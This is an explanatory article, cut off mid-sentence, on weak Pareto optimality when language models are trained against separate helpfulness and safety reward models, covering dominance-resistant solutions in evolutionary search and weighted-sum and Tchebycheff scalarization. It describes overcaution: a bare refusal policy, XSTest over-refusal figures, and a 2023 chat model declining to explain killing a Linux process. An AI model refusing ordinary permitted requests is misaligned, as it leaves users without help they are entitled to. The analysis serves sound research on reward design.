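# Weakly Pareto-optimal policies: can training against several reward models give up safety and still count as optimal?

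## What does "optimal" mean when a policy has several reward models?

A choice that serves several goals is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Weak Pareto optimality is a looser standard that requires only that no available alternative does better on every goal. Economists and engineers have long used both ideas. The same ideas now come up in training language models because developers want chat assistants to be useful and safe, and often score the two separately.

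The difference between the two standards matters for safety because an assistant can meet the looser one, weak Pareto optimality, while being far more dangerous than it needs to be and gaining nothing in return.

### Policies and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chat assistant, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the user's prompt as the situation, the whole response as the action, and the language model as the policy, since the model determines how probable each response is. Classic reinforcement learning problems involve long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, but here the episode usually ends after one response. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine, and call the possible actions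 its arms.

No formula separates good responses from bad ones, so developers estimate one from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person picks, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the picked response the higher score. For a prompt x with picked response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the usual training loss is

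−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the picked response pulls ahead. In the last stage the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

A reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, and hard enough optimisation turns up responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model. The reference is most often the instruction-following model from which this stage of training started. The full objective is to maximise

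E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models have identical output distributions, and large when π often produces responses that π_ref would almost never produce. A large β holds the policy near its starting point; a small β leaves more room to raise the reward.

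### Why developers keep two scores

One reward model would be enough if the more helpful response were always the safer one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and safety. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored near chance if the two qualities were unrelated, so this result means that, on these data, the response that looks better by one measure usually looks worse by the other.

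Bai and colleagues then trained a single reward model on the mixture, with good results, especially at larger sizes. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) instead uses two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It argues that a single model may have difficulty doing well at both and that annotators work better with separate guidelines. Its example is detailed bomb-making instructions, which could count as helpful but are plainly unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate models, with the helpfulness model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the safety model on the 8-billion-parameter version.

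More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data for *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part, and some on both. One of their tests, XSTest, pairs prompts that only sound dangerous with prompts that really are. When the right response was to answer, the harmlessness models scored the answer above the refusal just 5.76% of the time. When the right response was to refuse, they were correct 98.67% of the time. The helpfulness models showed the reverse pattern, at 91.36% and 11.51%, and models trained on both fell in between, at 63.91% and 86.08%. All of these were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai's group found that larger reward models handle both goals better, so mixing the two may well reduce accuracy less in current systems. The single-goal results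 are more useful here, because they show that a reward model trained only on harmlessness will score a flat refusal highly even when the question is innocent.

### When one policy beats another

With m reward models, a policy has m expected scores. Write Jᵢ(π) for the average score that reward model i gives to the responses of policy π, over all prompts. The list of these averages is the policy's objective vector:

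J(π) = ( J₁(π), …, J_m(π) )

This list records only how well the policy scores on each reward model, so it excludes the KL penalty. Higher is better for every entry. Much of the optimisation literature minimises instead, but this makes no real difference because maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*).

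A policy π′ dominates a policy π if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every i, and Jⱼ(π′) > Jⱼ(π) for some j.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy dominates it. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other available policy is strictly better on every objective at once, that is, if there is no π′ with

Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for every i.

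Every Pareto-optimal policy is also weakly Pareto-optimal, because a rival that is better on every objective would dominate it. Some weakly Pareto-optimal policies are not Pareto-optimal, and those are the subject here. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) defines the weak Pareto boundary as the set of objective vectors that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. At any point on it, some objective could improve without making any other worse. The paper studies evolutionary algorithms, which tend to accumulate dominance-resistant solutions near this boundary. These solutions are very poor on some objectives, but the algorithm seldom eliminates them because few others dominate them.

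Dominance is appealing partly because nobody has to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Multiplying all of one reward model's scores by ten also doesn't change which responses dominate others. But optimality depends on which responses are available. If a model cannot produce the response that would have dominated a bad one, the bad one may be optimal.

### Four responses to one prompt

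Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest under the roof, and the assistant has four possible responses. Response A explains how to burn the nest out with petrol. Response B gives full instructions for using a commercial spray, including protective clothing and a safe time of day. Response C says to keep away, offers a couple of general tips and suggests a pest controller. Response D declines to discuss it. Two reward models score them as follows.

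| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Pareto-optimal? | Weakly Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but unsafe | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| B, helpful and nearly safe | 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| C, cautious and partial | 0.3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| D, bare refusal | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The scores are invented, but the format is close to one in use. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and a formula combines them. A refusal can score as helpful if it includes an explanation and a constructive alternative, which is roughly the difference between C and D. Real models have also given responses like D. Lambert recalls a chat model from 2023 that, when asked how to kill a Linux process,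 declined to advise on harming processes "or any other living being".

B dominates A because it is just as helpful and much safer. C dominates D because it is just as safe and somewhat useful. But no response is more helpful than A or B, and none is safer than C or D. No response therefore beats any of the four on both scores, so all four pass the weak test on this prompt.

A policy may also mix the responses. If it gives A, B, C and D with probabilities a, b, c and d, its objective vector is

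( a + b + 0.3c , 0.9b + c + d ).

The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that use only B and C. Helpfulness plus seven times safety is 1 for A, 7.3 for B, 7.3 for C and 7 for D, so no policy can average more than 7.3, and every mixture of B and C averages exactly that. A policy that dominated such a mixture would have to average more than 7.3, so none does. Any policy that sometimes gives A or D is dominated, because replacing A with B raises safety without changing helpfulness, and replacing D with C raises helpfulness without changing safety.

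The weak boundary consists of two edges. Policies on the edge from A up to B, excluding B, have helpfulness 1 and safety anywhere from 0 to just under 0.9. Policies on the edge from D across to C, excluding C, have safety 1 and helpfulness anywhere from 0 to just under 0.3. The weak test accepts both needless danger and needless refusal, which are the same kind of mistake on different axes.

A policy that always recommends petrol is weakly Pareto-optimal because its helpfulness score is perfect, so no other policy can beat it on both scores. Oddly, it loses this status if it becomes slightly safer by refusing one time in a hundred. Its objective vector is then (0.99, 0.01), and B beats it on both scores.

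### One perfect score is enough

Any policy that maximises one of the objectives is weakly Pareto-optimal. If π maximises objective i, then Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) for every available policy π′. A policy strictly better than π on every objective would need Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π), so no such policy exists.

Nothing in the argument mentions the other objectives. They can take any value at all, including the worst possible one.

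Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the same fact in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* and illustrate it with a five-armed bandit that has two reward functions.

| Arm | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a₃ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a₄ | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| a₅ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Arm a₄ has the highest value on both rewards, so it is the only Pareto-optimal arm. Arm a₂ ties with it on the first reward and is therefore weakly Pareto-optimal, although its second reward is 0.5 lower. The remaining arms are not even weakly Pareto-optimal, because a₄ is better than each of them on both rewards. Qiu and colleagues consider only policies that always pull the same arm, but allowing mixtures changes little, because every mixture of a₂ and a₄ still has the highest possible first reward and so is weakly Pareto-optimal.

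Suppose the first reward is helpfulness and the second is safety. The two goals don't conflict in this bandit, since one arm is best at both, but the wasteful arm a₂ still passes the weak test. So weak optimality is not evidence that the policy faced a hard trade-off. The test also rejects a₃, even though a₃ is much safer than a₂.

### What mixing does to the boundary

In the wasps' nest example, the objective vectors of all possible policies fill a four-sided figure with corners A, B, C and D. More generally, whenever policies may randomise, the set of objective vectors is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because, for any two policies, a third can follow one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ on each prompt, and its expected scores are the average of theirs with the same weights. If there are finitely many prompts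 and responses, the set is a polytope, a figure with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner is the objective vector of a policy that never randomises.

For a single response to each prompt, this is a one-line calculation. It is harder when actions affect what happens next, as in a long conversation or a task with many steps, because changing the policy in one situation also changes how often later situations arise. For more than a decade, researchers believed the set could be irregular in such problems. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is convex for policies that randomise and follow the same rule at every step, and noted that older work on constrained decision problems implies the same result. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, showed that in the finite case it is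 a closed polytope with non-randomising policies at the corners. With two objectives, the Pareto-optimal part is a chain of straight segments joining neighbouring corners. Lu and colleagues stress that almost all points on such a chain need a policy that randomises. In the four-response example, B and C are the only points on the chain that can be reached without randomising.

With two reward models and free mixing of policies, convexity means that a policy can be weakly Pareto-optimal without being Pareto-optimal only at the ends of the trade-off curve. Suppose P is such a policy. Then another policy Q ties with P on one score, say helpfulness, and is safer. If a third policy R were more helpful than both, a mixture of mostly Q with a little R would be more helpful than P and still safer, so P would not be weakly Pareto-optimal. P must therefore already have the highest helpfulness available.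 The same argument applies with the scores swapped, so a needless loss of safety passes the weak test only at maximum helpfulness, and a needless refusal passes only at maximum safety.

If a policy must always give the same response, it can be only weakly Pareto-optimal without having the highest score on either measure. Suppose we add a response E, with helpfulness 0.3 and safety 0.95. C dominates E, but no single response beats E on both scores, so E is weakly Pareto-optimal. Zheng and colleagues draw a case of this kind, with the weak boundary inside a gap in the Pareto-optimal set. If the policy can mix responses, E is no longer weakly Pareto-optimal, because giving B a tenth of the time and C otherwise yields (0.37, 0.99), which is better on both scores.

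A real network may not be able to represent every mixture in one set of weights, so the vectors a particular training run can reach might not form a convex set. A developer with two trained models can still get any mixture of them by tossing a weighted coin to decide which one answers each prompt.

Suppose a thousand equally common prompts each have four responses scored like those above. A policy that gives B to 999 of them and A to the last has the vector (1, 0.8991). It is on the weak boundary, just below the Pareto-optimal (1, 0.9). A policy that always gives A is on the same boundary at (1, 0), so weak optimality doesn't measure how much safety a policy wastes. But a policy that wastes any safety can be weakly optimal only if it has maximum helpfulness on every prompt. If the policy with one dangerous answer also gives the cautious response C to one other prompt, its average helpfulness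 falls to 0.9993 and its safety is 0.8992, and the policy that always gives B scores higher on both.

Adding a third reward model that scores brevity loosens the standard further. A policy is now weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it on both helpfulness and brevity, because any policy that beat it on all three scores would have to beat it on those two. This holds however low its safety score is, and even if it doesn't have the top score on any of the three.

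The definitions alone don't settle whether a developer should worry about this. Training maximises a formula built from the scores rather than applying the weak test directly, and that formula may or may not give A and B the same value. Even if it does, the outcome depends on the training algorithm, which might produce B every time. The remaining questions are whether a policy that gives up safety for no gain can ever be optimal under a training objective, and whether training actually produces such a policy.

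## Why does the weak boundary trap evolutionary search?

Wasteful but weakly optimal solutions cause particular trouble in evolutionary search, where many algorithms use the dominance test directly to decide which solutions to keep. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm randomly changes a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and keeps the better ones. These algorithms are attractive because a single run can return a range of trade-offs for a person to choose from. In this field's test problems, lower values are usually better.

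### Survival by dominance

Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001), in *Failure of Pareto-Based MOEAs*, used an algorithm that contains little beyond the basic idea. It starts from a fixed number of random solutions and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two members of the population at random and make a new candidate from them, either by combining their variables (crossover) or by a small random change (mutation).
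2. If the candidate dominates a member, put it in that member's place.
3. If a member dominates the candidate, discard the candidate.
4. If neither is true but one member dominates another, put the candidate in the place of the worse one.
5. If no solution dominates any other, replace the member with the closest neighbours.

The last step keeps the population spread out. None of the steps depends on how much better or worse one solution is than another, so a solution that is slightly ahead on one objective and far behind on another is as safe from removal as a good compromise until another solution dominates it.

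*Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) calls NSGA-II the most popular and widely applied algorithm of its kind. NSGA-II makes a whole generation of offspring at once, pools them with their parents, and sorts the pool into layers, as *Provable Speedups From Dynamic Population Sizes in Evolutionary Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) also describes. The first layer contains every solution that nothing else in the pool dominates, the second contains those that only first-layer solutions dominate, and so on. NSGA-II fills the next population one layer at a time. When a layer only partly fits, it keeps the solutions with the largest crowding distance, which is the sum of the gaps between a solution's neighbours on each objective. A solution at either end of the range on some objective gets an infinite crowding distance, even if it is at the bad end.

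### Solutions that almost nothing dominates

It was natural to assume that a solution which survives this process for a long time must be close to optimal. Ikeda and his co-authors showed that the assumption fails on a very small problem. There are two variables, x and y, each between −50 and 50, and three quantities to minimise:

x², (x − 20)², y².

The first quantity is lowest at x = 0 and the second at x = 20, so they conflict. The third depends only on y, and setting y to 0 minimizes it without worsening the other two. The Pareto-optimal solutions are therefore those with y = 0 and x between 0 and 20.

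The point (8, 40) has values 64, 144 and 1,600. Most people would prefer (12, 6), with values 144, 64 and 36, but it is worse on the first objective and so doesn't dominate (8, 40). To dominate it, a solution needs x² ≤ 64, which means x is at most 8, and (x − 20)² ≤ 144, which means x is at least 8. So only solutions with x exactly 8 and y closer to zero dominate it. These lie on a line, and a mutation that adds random amounts to both variables has no chance of landing on it.

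The point (8, 40) is on the weak Pareto boundary because no solution improves the first two objectives together. So is every other point with x between 0 and 20 and y other than 0, a strip that covers about a fifth of the search space. When Ikeda and colleagues ran their algorithm with a population of 100, the solutions scattered over this whole strip, with y from −50 to 50. They also tried a predator-prey method that ignores dominance, in which each "predator" removes the solution within reach that is worst on one objective. This method had done worse on an ordinary test problem, where it kept many poor solutions, but here its population gathered near y = 0.

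They called solutions like (8, 40) dominance-resistant, and proved that a whole class of problems produces them. Suppose the objectives fall into two groups that depend on separate variables, as they do here, with x in one group and y in the other. If a solution is Pareto-optimal for the first group, anything that dominates it must tie with it on every objective in that group. A dominating solution can't be worse on any of those objectives, and if it were better on one, the original solution wouldn't be Pareto-optimal for the group. Exact ties are usually so rare that random search never finds them, however bad the original solution is on the second group.

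### The degree of dominance resistance

Zheng and colleagues turned resistance into a number. The degree of dominance resistance of a solution r is

1 / Pr( a randomly sampled objective vector dominates r ).

A degree of 50 means that one random draw in 50 would eliminate the solution. The calculation assumes that draws are uniform over the feasible region of objective space, which is the set of all achievable objective vectors. The probability is then the volume of the part of this region that dominates r, divided by the region's total volume. The calculation also assumes that the dominating part has no holes, so everything between r and the outer surface is achievable.

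The degree is infinite on the weak boundary. If z dominates a weakly Pareto-optimal solution r, then z must also be weakly Pareto-optimal, because anything strictly better than z on every objective would also be strictly better than r on every objective. So every solution that could eliminate r lies on the outer surface of the feasible region, which a uniform draw hits with probability zero because a surface has no volume.

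In the wasps' nest example, the achievable objective vectors form a four-sided figure with an area of 0.465. The policy that always recommends petrol is at (1, 0). Only points on the edge up to B dominate it, and the edge has no area, so the policy's degree is infinite. If it refuses one time in a hundred, it moves off the boundary to (0.99, 0.01), but the points that dominate it still form only a strip 0.01 wide and about 0.89 tall, which is 1.9% of the figure. Its degree is then about 52. If it refuses one time in a thousand, its degree is about 517. By comparison, a policy that tosses a fair coin between petrol and refusal scores (0.5, 0.5) and has a degree of about 2.

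The analysis depends heavily on the assumption of uniform sampling. Real algorithms make new solutions out of old ones, a process Zheng's group deliberately leave out. This omission can understate the problem, because the offspring of a resistant solution tend to land near it and may also be resistant. It can also overstate the problem, because a mutation that changes y and leaves x alone can turn (8, 40) into (8, 30), which dominates it. According to Ikeda's paper, an algorithm that stores numbers in binary and flips single bits can make this change, but it fails once the axes are rotated so that each variable affects all three objectives. How long a resistant solution survives can therefore depend greatly on how the algorithm generates new ones.

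For the same reason, the probability is zero only if the sampler puts no probability on the surface itself. The claim in Zheng's paper that it is zero for any random sampling method is therefore too strong. For example, a sampler that is equally likely to pick any of the four wasps' nest responses finds B a quarter of the time, which gives A a degree of 4. This doesn't settle which case is closer to language-model training.

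### Why more objectives make it worse

Weak boundaries differ in how many objectives cannot improve unless another gets worse. Zheng and his co-authors call this number ν (nu). The remaining objectives can improve without making another worse. There must be at least one of these, or the solution would be Pareto-optimal, so with m objectives ν is at most m − 1. With two objectives, ν can only be 1. The point (8, 40) has ν = 2, because only the third objective can improve without making another worse.

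The volume of the dominating region shrinks like Δ^ν as a solution gets close to the boundary, where Δ is its distance from it. This is easiest to see when a single solution is best on every objective. Suppose r falls short of the best value by s₁ on the first objective, s₂ on the second, and so on. A solution dominates r if none of its shortfalls is larger and at least one is smaller. The dominating solutions therefore fill a box with

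volume = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_m.

As r approaches a boundary with ν stuck objectives, ν of these sides shrink in proportion to Δ and the others stay the same length. So

volume ≈ constant × Δ^ν.

Suppose there are three reward scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better and every combination is achievable. If we draw all three scores uniformly at random, the result has a one in 100 chance of dominating a policy that scores (0.99, 0, 0), and a one in 10,000 chance of dominating one that scores (0.99, 0.99, 0). If we replace each 0.99 with 0.999, the chances fall to one in a thousand and one in a million.

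The paper proves the same rate for boundaries of any shape, provided that r is close enough and the trade-offs on the Pareto-optimal surface are never infinitely steep. The proof adds up the lengths of rays that leave r in every improving direction. Most rays reach the surface after a distance proportional to Δ and together contribute a volume of order Δ^m. Rays that point almost exactly along the free objectives can travel much further, but their directions must have a component no larger than about Δ along each of the ν stuck objectives, so they make up only a fraction of order Δ^ν of all rays. Because ν is smaller than m, these rays still contribute more volume than the others when Δ is small.

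A smaller dominating volume means a higher degree of resistance, so solutions near a boundary with larger ν are harder to remove. The last two sentences of the proof section state the opposite, but they look like a mistake, since the derivation just before them, the paper's conclusion and its worked cases all contradict them.

In one case with three objectives and a flat Pareto-optimal surface, the fitted curves put the dominating volume at a distance of 0.01 about one-thirtieth as large for ν = 2 as for ν = 1. The gap narrows for solutions whose bad objectives are only slightly bad. When the researchers moved the solutions close to the Pareto-optimal surface, the two curves crossed at a distance of about 0.54. Beyond that distance the ν = 2 solutions were easier to dominate, so the power law applies only near the boundary.

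Helpfulness and safety alone are thus the mildest case. Once brevity is scored as well, a needlessly unsafe policy can have two stuck objectives.

### Relaxing dominance

Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions*, measured how much resistant solutions harm NSGA-II's results. In DTLZ1, one of their test problems, the objectives of every Pareto-optimal solution add up to 0.5, while those of the worst solutions add up to about 551. With three objectives, NSGA-II's final solutions had an average total of 0.505. When the researchers removed a thin slice of the feasible region along each axis, the resistant region widened from a line to a strip about 0.001 across, and the average total rose to 54. With ten objectives, the average total was 432 even without this change.

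They blame crowding distance for much of this. Once hardly any solution dominates another, crowding distance determines which ones survive, and it favors solutions far from the rest, even those that are far away because they are terrible. But the effect varies a lot between problems. On a second three-objective problem, DTLZ2, the same cut lowered NSGA-II's performance score only from 0.644 to 0.636.

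They fix this by replacing each objective with a mixture of itself and the average of all the objectives. On the ten-objective DTLZ1, a mixture with just 1% of the average raised NSGA-II's hypervolume from 0 to 17.40, compared with 17.76 for the best competing algorithm. Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that a set of solutions dominates, up to a fixed reference point. On the harder DTLZ3, a 1% mixture reached only 8.70, while a 10% mixture reached 17.52.

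Ikeda's paper had proposed much the same thing in 2001 under the name α-domination. It may be hard to say exactly what a unit of one objective is worth in terms of another, but it is often easy to name a minimum. The paper's example is that a dollar is surely worth at least a tenth of a euro. In the wasps' nest example, this means comparing policies on two adjusted scores:

helpfulness + α × safety, and safety + α × helpfulness.

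With α = 0.01, A has adjusted scores of 1 and 0.01, while B has 1.009 and 0.91. The adjustment breaks the tie that protected A and makes B strictly better on both scores, so A fails even the weak test. D also fails, because C beats it by 0.31 to 0.01 and by 1.003 to 1. The points that beat A now cover some area, so a uniform draw would eliminate A about one time in 115, whereas before the adjustment it never would.

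A large α also removes some Pareto-optimal solutions. C scores 0.1 higher than B on safety but 0.7 lower on helpfulness, so B eliminates C once α reaches 1/7. In Ikeda's experiments on the problem with x and y, α = 1/3 brought the population close to the Pareto-optimal line but left only the part with x between 5 and 15. With α = 1/100, nearly the whole line from x = 0 to x = 20 qualified, but more solutions far from the line survived.

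Zheng and Wang, in *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* (2024), treat choosing α as choosing the highest exchange rate that a decision-maker will accept. With two objectives, a 1% mixture replaces each objective with a weighted sum that gives it a weight of 0.995 and the other a weight of 0.005. This rules out a solution only if some alternative gains at least 199 units on one objective for every unit lost on the other. Few people would mind losing such solutions, so a very small relaxation is often worthwhile.

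Other remedies drop dominance as the main criterion. Some algorithms split the problem into many single-objective problems with different weights, and others keep the solutions that add most to the hypervolume. In *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared five algorithms with remedies of these kinds against NSGA-II. On a three-objective variant of DTLZ1, the average distance from the true Pareto-optimal surface to the nearest solution found was 1.03 for NSGA-II and between 0.021 and 0.031 for the other five. But four of the five lost the ends of the trade-off curve on a problem whose curve is so steep at the ends that it resembles a weak boundary.

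### How many resistant solutions survive the remedies

Zheng's group tested three algorithms that already include a remedy. MultiGPO uses relaxed dominance. MOEA/D-Gen solves many single-objective problems, each minimising the largest weighted shortfall plus a small share of the total shortfall. IMOEA-ARP selects by hypervolume, which is slow to compute, so the group ran it only with three objectives. They ran the other two with three, four and five. The test problems, EMOP1 to EMOP3, have convex, flat and concave Pareto-optimal surfaces, and the group ran each algorithm 30 times on each problem.

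At every iteration of every run, the researchers counted the solutions within 0.05 of each kind of weak boundary. A solution that survives for a hundred iterations counts a hundred times, so the totals measure persistence as well as frequency. For MultiGPO on EMOP2, the flat problem, they were:

| Objectives | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 3 | ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,300 | 302,000 | – | – |
| 4 | 2,390 | 38,600 | 1,720,000 | – |
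| 5 | 435 | 21,400 | 391,000 | 3,900,000 |

With three objectives, each run evaluated 50,000 solutions. If every iteration evaluates as many new solutions as the population holds, the 30 runs contain about 1.5 million entries, and roughly a fifth of them were near a boundary with ν = 2. With five objectives and 180,000 evaluations per run, nearly three quarters were near a boundary with ν = 4. The number of solutions near a boundary rose with ν for all three algorithms, except that MOEA/D-Gen had more near boundaries with ν = 1 than with ν = 2 on the convex problem with four and five objectives. The paper suggests that MOEA/D-Gen's preset weights caused this exception.

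These totals are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because the boundaries also differ in size, and a large boundary collects more solutions than a small one even if each solution on it is easier to remove. An appendix includes another flat three-objective problem, EMOP4, which differs from EMOP2 only in the relative sizes of its boundaries. There MultiGPO's total was 126,000 near ν = 1 and 112,000 near ν = 2, so the order reversed, as it did for MOEA/D-Gen. The volume calculation better supports the claim about individual solutions. The experiments mainly show that resistant solutions remain common even when algorithms are designed to remove them.

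The researchers also measured how much the weak boundary harmed each algorithm's final solutions by comparing them with the solutions the same algorithm found on a version of the problem where every solution is Pareto-optimal. On EMOP2, MultiGPO's average error rose from 0.040 with three objectives to 0.086 with four and 0.120 with five. MOEA/D-Gen's rose from 0.074 with three objectives to 0.146 with four, then fell to 0.117 with five.

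In a final comparison of six algorithms on 16 new three-objective problems, none was best on a majority. IMOEA-ARP came first on six, MultiGPO on five, and two others shared the other five. MultiGPO was best on all three problems that combined a continuous Pareto-optimal surface with weak boundaries that were large in every direction, but it came last on four of the five problems where the surface had gaps. Relaxed dominance may partly explain these last-place results, because at its default setting it can misclassify an isolated piece of the true optimum as a set of resistant solutions.

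## Which ways of combining rewards accept a needless loss of safety?

Gradient-based training needs a single number to increase, so several objectives need a scalarization, a rule that combines them into one number. A needlessly unsafe policy can be optimal under some scalarizations but not others.

The results below describe the best policies under each rule when the training objective uses only the reward scores. If the objective adds a KL penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference model might give, so even a good rule may leave a policy that occasionally recommends petrol.

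### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Training maximises

w₁J₁(π) + … + w_mJ_m(π)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If every weight is positive, every optimum is Pareto-optimal. Suppose a policy π′ dominated an optimum π. Every term of the sum would be at least as large for π′ and one would be larger, so π′ would have the higher total and π would not be an optimum.

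The proof fails if a weight is zero, because the dominating policy might improve only a score with zero weight. The optimum is still weakly Pareto-optimal, since a policy that was better on every score would also be better on those with positive weight. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, draw the same distinction for language models.

In the wasps' nest example, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety.

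| Response | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | w |
| B (1, 0.9) | 0.9 + 0.1w |
| C (0.3, 1) | 1 − 0.7w |
| D (0, 1) | 1 − w |

B scores highest when the weight on helpfulness, w, is above 12.5%, and C scores highest when it is below. B's lead over A is 0.9(1 − w), which disappears only when safety has no weight. Every mixture of A and B is then optimal, including the policy that always recommends petrol. Similarly, D ties with C only when helpfulness has no weight.

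For policies that may randomise, Qiu and colleagues also prove the converse. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, and every weakly Pareto-optimal policy does so if zero weights are also allowed. A policy that is weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal can therefore maximise a weighted sum only if at least one weight is zero. The positive-weight result depends on the set of objective vectors having flat sides. On a rounded front, the Pareto-optimal policy with the highest helpfulness might maximise the weighted sum only when safety has zero weight.

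Developers who care about safety can still give it zero weight unintentionally. A safety problem that no reward model measures effectively has zero weight. Some methods also train one expert model per score and combine the experts afterwards. Lee and colleagues describe two of these: Rewarded Soups averages the experts' parameters, and multi-objective decoding mixes their next-token probabilities. Each expert's training gives zero weight to every score but one, so the helpfulness expert could be A and the safety expert could be D. If combining them worked like choosing between them with a fair coin, the result would score (0.5, 0.5), whereas choosing between B and C the same way would score (0.65, 0.95). A later method, Bone Soups, trains its experts on uneven mixtures of the scores, which avoids the problem as long as every score keeps some weight.

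A very small weight on safety is enough for the theorem but may not be enough in practice. With 1% of the weight on safety, B scores 0.999 and A scores 0.99, so a training run that ends at A is within 1% of the best possible total. More generally, a run that stops within ε of the optimum may still needlessly give up an amount of safety as large as ε divided by the safety weight.

### The complaint about non-convex fronts

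Weighted sums are often criticized for a different reason. According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), weighted sums find only the convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal objective vectors. If the front curves inward, they find only its endpoints.

We can see how this happens by adding a response F to the example, with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 0.92. It is safer than B and more helpful than C, so no single response dominates it. But no weights make F the best response, because its weighted sum is higher than B's only when w is below about 0.048 and higher than C's only when w is above about 0.21.

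This is no loss if the policy can randomise, because a weighted sum can then reach every part of the front. Giving B and C half the time each yields (0.65, 0.95), which beats F on both scores.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that the limitation is especially serious for language models, because the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. This relation makes training harder, but it doesn't by itself create a gap in the Pareto front. A language model already randomises its responses, so a gap would appear only if the network couldn't represent the mixtures of policies that would fill it.

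Missing a good policy is a different fault from accepting a wasteful one. A dominated policy never maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, whether or not policies may randomise.

Weighted sums give poor control over the trade-off. In the example, every w above 0.125 gives pure B and every w below it gives pure C. At 0.125 all mixtures of B and C tie, so no value of w selects a particular mixture. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization partly for this reason.

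### Tchebycheff scalarization

This rule sets a target for each score and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of λᵢ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) )

Here λᵢ is the weight on score i, and the target zᵢ is slightly above the best value any policy can reach on that score. Only the largest shortfall affects the result, so improving any other score doesn't change it.

Over all choices of positive weights, the optima are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. One direction is easy: a policy that was better on every score would have smaller shortfalls throughout, and so a smaller maximum. For the other direction, Tan, Zhao and Xia (2025), in *A class of weighted Tchebycheff preference relations and multi-objective optimization*, use weights made to fit the policy. Take any weakly Pareto-optimal π and set

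λᵢ = 1 / ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ).

All of π's weighted shortfalls are now 1. A policy with a smaller maximum would have every weighted shortfall below 1, so it would be better than π on every score. No such policy exists, so π is optimal for these weights. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1 without changing which policies are optimal.

So some positive weights make even A optimal. If both targets are 1.05, which is 0.05 above the best scores, A falls short by 0.05 on helpfulness and 1.05 on safety. The weights that make it optimal are then in the ratio 21 to 1, with about 95.5% on helpfulness.

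Less extreme weights also let in some waste. With 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, no policy can get the helpfulness term below 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A policy with full helpfulness reaches this value as long as its safety term is no larger:

0.1 × (1.05 − safety) ≤ 0.045, so safety ≥ 0.6.

Every policy with helpfulness 1 and safety between 0.6 and 0.9 is therefore optimal, including one that recommends petrol a third of the time and the spray otherwise. With weights of 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.05 on safety, safety can be as low as 0.1, so an optimal policy may recommend petrol eight times in nine. With the weights swapped, policies that refuse needlessly are optimal instead, with safety 1 and helpfulness anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

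The weights and targets together limit the waste. When helpfulness is at its maximum and sets the largest shortfall, the lowest safety that the rule accepts is

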